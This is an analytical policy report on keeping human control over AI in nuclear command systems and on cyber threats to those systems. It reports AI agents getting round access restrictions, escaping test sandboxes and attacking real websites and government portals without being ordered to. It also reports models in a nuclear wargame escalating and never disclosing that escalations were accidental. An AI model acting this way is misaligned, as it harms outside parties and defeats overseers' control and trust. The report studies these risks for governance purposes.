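Some American specialists think the phrase is also misleading because it suggests that someone supervises a weapon continuously from launch to impact, which is rarely possible. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The United States sets a higher standard for nuclear weapons.

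### What governments have promised

In an August 2022 paper, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The word "informing" extends the promise to work done before a decision, such as assessing sensor data and briefing the leader, and "executing" extends it to later steps, including transmitting orders. The paper does not mention AI, as Jack Shanahan points out in an article for the Arms Control Association, so the promise should apply to any kind of automation.

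In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement covers only the decision itself. It would still allow a program to detect the missiles, assess the attack, recommend a strike and, once a person had made the decision, transmit the order.

The Trump administration's position is closer to the 2022 paper. In a report for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference in May 2026, the administration promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Biden administration's commitment had covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions. Dropping that phrase may mean nothing, but a lawyer could argue that having one person somewhere in the briefing process now satisfies the commitment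 to keep a human in the loop when informing the president.

In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. This principle applies after the president has decided, so it does not limit how much of the president's advice comes from a machine.

Russia's position has become firmer. In December 2024 the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because even the AI his forces were introducing for routine operations needed more study. That judgement could change as the technology improves. Russia's report to the 2026 NPT conference was less conditional, saying that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in the nuclear field,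 under strict oversight by the highest political and military leaders. It did not list the functions this covers.

China said in a November 2025 white paper that humans must take ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons systems must stay under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This wording addresses unauthorised launches, but a mistaken launch could meet both requirements, because the order is authorised and a human is responsible for it.

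India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use and urges every nuclear state to endorse it. It has also endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The blueprint repeats the 2022 wording about informing and executing nuclear decisions, so Pakistan has accepted a broader principle than India or China.

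Su and colleagues found no clear official stance from Israel or North Korea on human control of nuclear decisions in October 2025, and the Arms Control Association's survey, last reviewed in July 2026, lists none. Israel does not acknowledge its arsenal, so it can hardly promise to control it in a particular way. North Korea's 2022 law on automatic strikes seems to conflict with human control, although "automatic" could mean that officers have standing orders to fire.

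| State | Most recent position | Does it cover the information behind a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions (2026) | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Human control of all critical actions (2022), endorsed again through the 2024 blueprint | Yes |
| France | Repeated its 2022 commitment in 2026 | Yes |
| Russia | Human judgement plays a decisive role (2026) | Unclear |
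| China | Humans take ultimate responsibility (2025) | No |
| India | Decisions remain under human control (2026) | No |
| Pakistan | Meaningful human control of decisions; endorsed the 2024 blueprint | Yes, through the blueprint |
| Israel | No clear official position | No |
| North Korea | No clear official position | No |

Even the broader promises leave it to each government to decide which actions are "critical". No nuclear-armed state has published a list.

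### Votes at the United Nations

Many governments without nuclear weapons want more than separate national promises. On 1 December 2025, they passed UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI.

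Six nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three opponents were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists only the opponents, so it does not show whether those three supported the resolution, abstained or did not vote.

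Four of the six had already promised some form of human control, but their votes do not necessarily contradict those promises. The resolution covers whole command systems, while the 2022 paper covered only critical actions. The resolution's opening lines also call the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence could object to the wider scope or to that statement and still keep a human in its own launch procedure.

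The three Western governments may also prefer a different forum. In a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) on that autumn's nuclear texts, France, the United Kingdom and the United States called the NPT the foundation for achieving a world without nuclear weapons. They also made their 2022 promise at an NPT conference, which is consistent with this preference, but neither fact establishes why they opposed this resolution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to Washington's broader views on advanced AI.

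A year earlier, in December 2024, Russia had told the UN that international agreements should not use terms such as "meaningful human control", because international law does not define them. Russia, Israel, North Korea and the United States also opposed a more general resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. France and Britain neither opposed that resolution nor abstained, so their objection seems to be specifically to the nuclear one.

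The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, sees a split between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The split exists but has exceptions. A third of the opponents have no nuclear weapons, and a third of the nuclear-armed states did not join the opposition.

A year later, on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons repeated the call, warning that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise nuclear risks and urging the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the meeting had still influenced the nuclear-armed states. She cited a British inquiry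 into the veterans of its nuclear tests and a wider French compensation law, neither of which concerns AI.

Some governments without nuclear weapons are uneasy about the principle of human control. Su and colleagues report that officials feared it might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Because of these doubts, the United States left the principle out of its 2023 declaration on military AI when seeking supporters. The treaty parties avoided this problem by also demanding an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons, but that demand makes their text even harder for a nuclear-armed government to endorse.

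### Free decisions based on wrong assessments

Suppose an AI program reports 40 approaching missiles with 95% confidence. Officers pass the assessment on, a general describes the options, and the president orders retaliation. People then authenticate the order and turn the keys. If the program was wrong, the launch is a mistake, but it complies with Rule 14, the Biden-Xi statement and section 1638. Whether it breaks the 2022 promise depends on how much the officers did before passing the assessment on.

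AI can also influence nuclear decisions from outside the warning system. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise reports of a rival's troop movements, and the summary might persuade commanders that war is close. If an ambiguous radar signal arrived a day later, they would be more likely to believe it, without knowing that a model had shaped their expectations. Shanahan therefore wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would be a large task, because the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many other networks feed information into them.

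Experiments on automation bias suggest that people often would not examine the machine's conclusion critically enough to catch the error. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

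Experience helps people resist wrong advice from AI, but not enough to make them reliable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans shown with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

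If an officer followed wrong advice as often as the students did, the officer would stop only 35% of the machine's errors. A second officer who judged independently would raise that to about 58%, since both would accept the error 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65).

Students and radiologists are an imperfect guide to how missile-warning officers would behave, because the officers train for false alarms and know how serious a mistake would be. The officers on duty in 1979, 1980 and 1983 did doubt their computers, but their equipment failed often enough to justify it. An officer whose AI system has made no mistakes in ten years of daily use has much less reason to be suspicious, so a more reliable program's rare errors could be harder to catch.

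People can also trust an AI system too little. Saltini and Pan (2024) warn in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that operators who distrust a system may hesitate when they need to act quickly. An officer in a warning centre might also dismiss the system's correct finding that an alarm is false. Training that only teaches officers to doubt the system would make this mistake more common.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

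To study the advice itself, some researchers have had AI models play a leader in a war game. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises two such studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis, and Payne reports that the models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to the scenario's wording. He objects that such studies usually involve single decisions or simple payoffs, which leave no room for reputation and learning.

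Payne, who works at King's College London, set up longer games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that were described only in words and ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. For scoring, Payne gave each option a hidden value from −95 to 1,000.

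The side with the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Twelve games also had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps higher, and the opponent was not told that the escalation was unintended.

The widely quoted 95% is the share of games (20 of 21) in which at least one side took an action with a value of 450 or more. The option at 450 is a limited nuclear strike on a military target, but two of the five options above it, at 850 and 950, are threats to attack cities or final warnings before doing so. A game in which a model only made such a threat would still count as nuclear use, so the true share of games with nuclear use may be lower. An accident could also bring a game to 450 or more when neither model had chosen to go that high.

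The 95% is also a share of games rather than of the roughly 650 decisions the models made. Payne could observe the opponent's reaction in a later turn after only 28 of the turns with an action at 450 or above, and the opponent backed down after four of those 28. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lower step but accidents escalated its action to all-out war.

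The rules explain part of this behaviour, because escalation could help a model win and would kill nobody. In one scenario, the models were told that a rival was preparing a first strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne did not run the same games with people, so the study can't show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been under these rules.

Some of the results are still worrying for anyone who might use such a model as an adviser. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 line in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. A test without a deadline would therefore have made it look cautious, but a real missile alert leaves only minutes to decide.

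Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Each time, the program notified the model responsible and prompted it to consider telling its opponent. No model disclosed that an escalation was unintended, and the opponents treated these escalations as deliberate. An AI adviser that behaved this way after an accidental launch would discourage the warning call that could prevent retaliation.

In one encouraging case, the first-strike scenario, Claude noted that its intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on flawed information could start the war it was meant to prevent. Claude did not escalate at first, but it later raised the pressure and won. The same kind of model can therefore question a warning in one turn and recommend escalation several turns later.

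Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. He points out that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His study shows how three models played leaders in a particular game, but not how often a human leader would follow their advice. To learn that, researchers would need to give experienced officials the same crisis with no adviser, a sound adviser or a faulty one, and compare their choices.

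### The case for AI in early warning

Human judgement can also fail without AI, because leaders can be tired, frightened or badly briefed. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, argues that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, but warns that its weaknesses could raise the risk of nuclear use subtly and without warning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks AI could continuously check that command systems are working during a crisis and help warning centres characterise an attack faster and more accurately.

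These benefits could directly prevent a mistaken launch. A program that detects a failing satellite sensor within seconds removes one reason for alarm, and better tracking could show that a missile is heading out to sea. A ban on all AI in NC3 would lose these benefits. It would also come late in the United States, where in March 2026 the head of Strategic Command described AI as integral to the command's mission, according to Kimball.

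The features that make AI useful in nuclear decision-making are often the same ones that make it dangerous. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) describes many of the risks and benefits as heavily interconnected. A program that condenses data from a hundred sensors into one sentence saves time by leaving out the detail that would expose its errors. A state that fears missing a stealthy attack may also make the program more sensitive, which produces more false alerts.

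Using AI to detect attacks faster helps only if people get to use the time it saves. If AI identifies an attack three minutes sooner, a promise of "human control" would allow a president to spend those minutes looking for mistakes, but it would also allow military planners to use them to launch sooner.

### Turning the principle into rules

Vague wording is easier for rivals to agree on, and Biden and Xi might have agreed on nothing if they had first needed to define "control". But the vagueness now makes the next step difficult. The United States and China do not even mean the same thing by NC3. Su and colleagues write that China uses the term mainly for software and applications in technical command systems, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces. Saltini and Pan call promises of human control "little more than an illusion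 of safety" unless states can also keep the risk of an inadvertent launch below a set limit. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

A code could begin by setting separate limits for each function. Su and colleagues suggest that regulators could borrow from the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses. For nuclear command, such limits might look like this:

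| Function | What AI may do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Report faults | Decide whether to disconnect equipment |
| Sensor analysis | Flag and classify signals | Compare the result with the original data |
| Attack assessment | List the evidence for and against an attack | Confirm the attack by a route without AI |
| Strike options | Assist with planning in peacetime | Choose and present all options in a crisis |
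| Launch orders | Nothing | Issue, authenticate and carry out the order |

These limits are easier to apply than a general promise because an engineer can tell whether a given program breaks them. Outsiders could not check this, so each state would have to police itself.

The third row, separate confirmation, matters most for preventing mistaken launches. At least one sensor's data would have to reach the officers without passing through any AI model, so that a single faulty model could not produce both the alarm and its confirmation. A state could then not act on an attack that only its AI had detected. That restriction is acceptable for a launch decision, because an attack large enough to threaten a country's whole arsenal would probably appear on older sensors too. AI should still be allowed to warn that an alarm may be false. Such a warning should prompt officers to check but should not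 cancel the alert, because an intruder could otherwise use the program to hide a real attack.

Nikita Gryazin's proposed standard would let decision-makers question an AI system's assumptions and confidence. Displaying that confidence as a percentage could do harm, because nobody can check whether the figure is accurate. A weather service can check whether it rains on 70% of the days when it forecasts a 70% chance, but there have been no nuclear missile attacks against which to check a "95% chance of attack". Officers would learn more from a list of which sensors agree, which report nothing and what evidence a real attack should have produced by now.

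If a warning program handles 3,000 varied test cases without a false alert, its owners can be about 95% confident that it gives false alerts in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. This holds only for situations that resemble the tests, not for surprises like the sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm. Tests should cover the officers as well as the software, and should run the same cases with and without a deadline, because a deadline changed GPT-5.2's choices so much.

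Saltini and Pan would go further and set a numerical limit, for example a risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. They count launches based on false data as accidental. Their model is the civilian nuclear industry. In 1986, American regulators set a target of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation and gave operators some freedom in how to meet it. To estimate the risk of accidental launch, engineers would draw an event tree, which starts from a fault and follows each safeguard that might stop it.

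Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system falsely reports an attack once in ten years. Other equipment fails to correct the error 1 time in 100, officers then miss it 1 time in 50, and the leader then orders a launch 1 time in 100. The yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5 million, which is twice the ceiling of 1 in 10 million. If automation bias makes the officers miss the error 1 time in 5, the risk rises tenfold to 1 in 500,000, even though a human is still in the loop.

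The method is more useful than the ceiling because engineers can use it to identify which safeguard to improve, whereas no state could honestly demonstrate that it meets a limit of 1 in 10 million. Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly risk of a US-Russian war through a mistaken launch at 0.001% to 7%, and even the lowest figure is 100 times the proposed ceiling. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that the lowest achievable level is still too high. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would reveal how little a promise of human control guarantees.

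Su and colleagues raise the idea of a shutdown mechanism for AI, similar to one that technology companies promised for their most capable models in Seoul in 2024. In a warning centre, switching off the AI must leave the original sensor displays running, since a sudden loss of data could itself cause alarm. Crews would also need regular practice in working without the AI.

A code could forbid a leader to order a launch on an AI-supported warning until officers had reviewed the underlying data for a minimum time, say five minutes. This might be feasible when a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, but it would often be impossible for a submarine attack at close range or a missile fired between India and Pakistan. Exempting short flights would remove the protection where a hurried mistake is most likely. Alternatively, the code could say that a state without time for the review must not launch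 on that warning and must wait for other evidence or the first detonation. India and China, with their no-first-use policies, could accept this more easily than the United States or Russia.

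## A rule against cyber operations on nuclear command systems

A state that keeps people in charge of every step in its own NC3 still cannot control what rivals do to that network. A crisis could begin when technicians find an intruder who has damaged nothing, and their government has to judge why the intruder was there.

### Spying and sabotage begin alike

Futter (2016), writing for the British defence institute RUSI, discussed the theft of nuclear secrets separately from the sabotage of nuclear systems. On a network, both begin with the same access, since spies and saboteurs alike need to get into a command system and stay unnoticed. Technicians who find an intruder can often work out what the intruder has copied or changed so far, but not what would have come next, which the government behind the intrusion may not have decided.

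An intrusion meant for defence causes the same problem. A state might enter a rival's command network only to get early notice of an attack, but the rival would still find an intruder in the system that carries its launch orders. The political scientist Ben Buchanan called this the "cybersecurity dilemma". Bombers are easier to judge because satellite images show how many there are and when they return to their hangars, whereas a military command that removes one piece of foreign code does not know whether there is more.

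A leader who fears losing control of nuclear forces has a reason to delegate launch authority or fire sooner, and might also raise the alert level or send mobile launchers out of their bases. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) quotes a 1987 warning by Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, that the superpowers could come to fear their own vulnerability enough to seriously consider striking first.

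Some governments have also said publicly that such attacks could lead to nuclear use. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider a nuclear response. Russia's 2024 deterrence policy contains a similar condition. North Korea went further in a 2022 law, threatening to fire first if an attack on "important strategic objects" seems near, as Schneider (2026) notes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. She thinks it would take little to make a state with a small arsenal fire first. These threats may discourage sabotage, but they do not help an officer distinguish it from spying.

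### Equipment that serves two purposes

Entanglement, the sharing of equipment between nuclear and conventional forces, makes the problem worse. The US military's best-protected communications satellites, for example, carry both nuclear orders and conventional military traffic. A rival in a conventional war would have good reason to attack them and could not easily disable one service without the other.

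James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist whom Schneider quotes, argues that both sides in a US-Chinese or US-Russian war would have strong incentives to attack shared systems. These attacks could badly degrade the nuclear command of one or both countries even if nobody had targeted it. Acton adds that scholars have mostly considered American attacks on Chinese or Russian equipment, but that attacks in the other direction could be just as dangerous.

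If a state suddenly lost its warning data and the links to its forces during a war, the loss would look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Schneider expects deliberate nuclear use mainly when an operation threatens a state's control over its weapons, and inadvertent use mainly when an operation leaves the state unsure of what is happening. An attack on a shared satellite could both threaten that control and cause that uncertainty.

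Some scholars think, however, that sharing systems between nuclear and conventional forces encourages restraint, because attackers may leave a satellite alone if they know it carries nuclear orders. A state might even keep its networks entangled to protect its conventional forces. That protection depends on the attackers knowing that the system they have broken into has a nuclear role, and on their superiors caring about that role.

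### A crisis over Taiwan, step by step

The following scenario is hypothetical, and each government in it has only conventional aims.

1. China blockades Taiwan, and American warships sail towards the island. Neither government makes a nuclear threat.
2. Chinese military hackers enter a ground station that serves an American communications satellite. They want to read orders to the warships and, if fighting starts, delay them. The satellite also carries nuclear orders.
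3. American technicians find the intrusion. They can see that the hackers reached equipment that handles both kinds of traffic, but not which kind the hackers wanted.
4. The United States takes the station offline to clean it. In case the hackers are elsewhere in the network too, it spreads its bombers over more airfields and sends up an airborne command post.
5. Chinese analysts see the bombers disperse and notice that a military satellite link has gone quiet. Few people in Beijing know about the hacking operation, so the analysts do not realise that it caused both.
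6. That night, Chinese engineers find American code in a missile command network. American hackers put it there to stop conventional missiles from hitting the warships, but the network also serves nuclear units. China sends its mobile nuclear launchers out of their bases.
7. American satellites detect the launchers moving.

Each government has now found an intruder in its nuclear network and seen its rival prepare nuclear forces. Nobody has used a computer to interfere with a weapon, and a careful officer might have recommended each response. As the earlier calculation about double alarms showed, these are the conditions in which leaders are most inclined to believe a false missile warning.

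The fourth step in this story is the weakest. A government that finds hackers in its networks every month might clean the station's systems and carry on. According to Schneider's review, case studies, surveys and wargames have found little evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. She and Sarah Kreps suggested that cyberattacks provoke less emotion than visible uses of force. But the cases in that research are mostly ordinary hacking, and there is no publicly proven case of a cyberattack on a government's nuclear command during a war.

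### What players did with a cyber weapon

To study that situation, Schneider and colleagues ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, at sites including the US Naval War College, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong nuclear neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and took over the region. In the second, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

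The organisers assigned each team at random to one of four conditions. Some teams received a cyber weapon that could cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Others were in both situations, or neither. The two situations were described in almost the same words, including a "high probability of success" and an unknown duration. Teams then chose from 16 possible actions and wrote a plan. They had no live opponent, so every team faced the same events.

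| Condition | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario | Used the cyber weapon, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Weapon and weakness | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Weakness only | 28% | 0% | Not given one |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | Not given one |

The players escalated because they held the cyber weapon, and those who only feared one were more cautious. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Only nine of the 97 teams in the second scenario did, and all nine had the cyber weapon. If the cyber weapon had made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from the roughly half of teams that held it would be below 1%. The gap between 21% and 11% amounts to a few teams and may be due to chance.

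In the teams that had only the weakness, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work. In the second scenario, these teams were also the least likely to put their forces on alert.

Having the cyber weapon also encouraged teams to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces by other means. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a plan to disable those forces. Twenty relied on the cyber weapon, 19 combined it with attacks such as air strikes, and four planned attacks without it. More than 30% of the teams that had not received the cyber weapon included one in their plans. Many players considered it less likely to cause escalation than an air strike because it was covert.

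Fear instead led some teams with the weakness to let lower commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate retaliation, so that a cyberattack could not prevent a nuclear response. This effect matters more for accidents. One team planned to authorise local commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its NC3 alone. Under that plan, a commander who mistook a computer failure for a cyberattack could have started a nuclear war.

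A team's own weakness did not reliably discourage it from using the weapon. In the first scenario, 45% of teams with only the weapon used it, and teams that also had the weakness used it about half as often. In the second scenario, teams with both used it more often than teams with only the weapon. Mutual vulnerability may therefore restrain states in a mild crisis but not in a severe one. Teams with a nuclear expert attacked the neighbour's NC3 less often than other teams in the second scenario (58% against 80%), but six of the 48 teams with an expert used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the 49 without one. The organisers did not deliberately spread experts evenly across conditions, so the comparisons between teams with and without experts are weaker evidence than those in the table.

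The game has limits that matter for a code of conduct. Its cyber weapon was far more powerful than a real one is likely to be, and Schneider and colleagues say that such a weapon would need a highly centralised target with few backups. About 71% of the players were American. Most importantly, the players knew about the weakness but never experienced an attack. The game therefore tested the fear of a future intrusion, and it is weak evidence of how officers would react if their screens had just gone blank.

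### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In the Taiwan scenario, a person in Beijing or Washington ordered each intrusion. Several incidents in 2026 show that an AI agent, a program that acts on its own to complete a task, can break into a system without anyone ordering it to.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal test of its abilities. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that an Australian government statistics portal blocked the agent from some of the information. The agent got round the restriction, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The Australian government said the agent had not accessed individual medical data. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its models "took actions we did not intend".

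OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told the Australian agency on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. Australia had not detected it. Neither the company nor the victim knew what had happened for the first 54 days, and only the company knew for the next 30. If a nuclear rival had found a similar intrusion in its own network and asked Washington about it during those 54 days, American officials could have checked with every agency and still mistakenly denied any involvement in good faith.

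In July, OpenAI models left a test environment and hacked another company, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). Doan's *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* identifies the company as the AI platform Hugging Face. It also describes a September incident in which another OpenAI system reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be closed. A staff member acknowledged the alarm within three minutes, but the training did not stop automatically as expected. More than two hours passed, several times the flight time of an intercontinental missile, before someone stopped it by hand.

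Anthropic's incidents instead resulted from a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the environment for testing its models' hacking skills connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The test instructions described a simulation without internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic dated the earliest incidents to April and stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began.

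In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases of its models taking unintended actions on outside websites, some of them run by American government agencies. The models had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms and bypassed restrictions on public data, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The company considered the impact minimal.

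The Australian case involved an agent that went beyond its task, while the models in Anthropic's hacking tests treated real targets as practice ones. Either mistake could happen in a military setting. An agent asked only to collect information about a rival's radars might break into a radar network to get it. An agent rehearsing against a copy of a rival's command system might reach the real system because someone had connected the wrong cable.

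None of the disclosed cases involved a nuclear network, and Lindsay's point that such networks are hard to enter remotely still applies. But a rival might be alarmed to find an AI agent even in a commercial ground station or a contractor's maintenance network, and these are becoming easier to enter as AI gets better at finding software flaws.

### Four rules, from narrow to broad

Under the narrowest useful rule, states would promise not to alter, block or falsify data in another state's missile-warning systems or in the channels that carry its nuclear orders, but they could still spy on them. A broader rule would forbid any unauthorised access to those systems, whatever the purpose. A third would also cover attacks that no person had chosen to start, and a fourth would require states to give their own nuclear communications separate equipment.

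| Rule | What states could still do | Effect on the Taiwan scenario |
|---|---|---|
| No disruption of NC3 | Spy on it, and keep access that they could later use for sabotage | Both sides may still enter the shared networks, so the alarm at steps 3 and 6 remains |
| No intrusion into NC3 | Use satellites, radio interception and human sources | Both sides must stay out of networks that also direct conventional forces |
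| No autonomous AI intrusion into NC3 | Order an attack themselves | None, because people ordered both intrusions |
| Separate nuclear communications | Attack conventional networks | Hackers can target the warships' or missiles' network without entering a nuclear one |

Crawford's draft covers parts of the first, second and fourth rules, but its wording leaves gaps. Rule 11 protects a nuclear state's high command from attack and its "national technical means" (the satellites and other sensors a state uses to check compliance with treaties) from interference. The rule applies "in nuclear operations", and Crawford's commentary addresses states already in a conflict, so it is unclear whether the rule covers an intrusion in peacetime.

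Rule 12 forbids "countermeasures or other measures of reprisal" against NC3. In international law, a countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes in response to another state's unlawful act, to make that state stop. A reprisal is roughly the wartime equivalent. Read literally, Rule 12 would forbid a state from hacking a rival's NC3 in retaliation but would not cover an unprovoked hack. A ban on disrupting NC3 for any reason, in peace or war, would better serve Crawford's aim of giving leaders time to assess events.

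Crawford justifies Rule 9, on separate nuclear communications, by arguing that an enemy will attack military communications early in any war, and that a state whose nuclear links fail along with them might launch because of missing or incorrect information. Separation would help in the Taiwan scenario, but Schneider shows that it can also create a new danger. She compares networks by whether they share components and whether they depend on a few large hubs:

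| | A few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Separate | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

The problem in the bottom-left cell is that if a state moves its nuclear traffic onto a separate network that depends on a few hubs, an attacker knows exactly what to hit and can be confident of the result. In the wargame, that kind of confidence led players to plan larger attacks. Rule 9 should therefore also require many independent routes, although this is the most expensive design and nuclear commands may prefer tighter central control. Schneider offers these predictions from network theory as hypotheses.

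The third rule comes from Melanie Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao, who published their proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might not be able to tell an accident from an ordered attack. Jiang wants explicit red lines against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems and against AI that decides on nuclear use by itself, as well as added protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

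The Straits Times reported that neither government had publicly endorsed these ideas. They are still the most timely of the four, because they deal with the kind of event that companies disclosed in 2026. Jiang also worries that one country's security software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country's software might treat that response as an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

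A rule about who may "start" an attack would not have covered the Australian incident, though, because nobody started an attack; someone gave an agent a research task. A second sentence should require states to keep AI agents away from rivals' nuclear networks whatever task the agents are doing, for example by blocking connections with controls the agent cannot change. The rule should cover companies as well as armed forces, because companies have been responsible for every case so far.

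### What earlier agreements say

In June 1989 the American and Soviet military chiefs signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities. It requires each side to take measures to prevent four activities, including "interfering with command and control networks" in a way that could harm the other side's personnel or damage its equipment. It defines interference as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems that carry signals and information for controlling forces. A side that detects interference may tell the other, which must stop it quickly if its own forces are responsible.

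This agreement is the closest precedent for a ban on disruption, and it does not name any particular network. However, it applies only in peacetime, to forces operating near each other. It was meant for ships and aircraft jamming each other's radios, so it would not cover a hacker on another continent. It also does not cover spying, because copying a file does not hamper or interrupt a network.

A second group of precedents protects satellites. In New START, the United States and Russia each promised "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party", but this promise lapsed with the treaty in February 2026. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles contained similar promises, but ended in 2002 and 2019 respectively. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty also has a non-interference clause, but it covers only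 the means of monitoring limits on underground nuclear tests.

Crawford cites agreements of this type as precedent for Rule 12, and they show that rivals can agree to leave each other's most sensitive sensors alone. But the agreements protected those sensors as a means of checking treaty compliance, so they arguably didn't cover a satellite that only warned of attack, although some satellites do both. China was never a party to these treaties. A new promise would have to name missile warning as the protected purpose, and according to War on the Rocks, the great powers have little interest in the sort of treaty that contained the old one.

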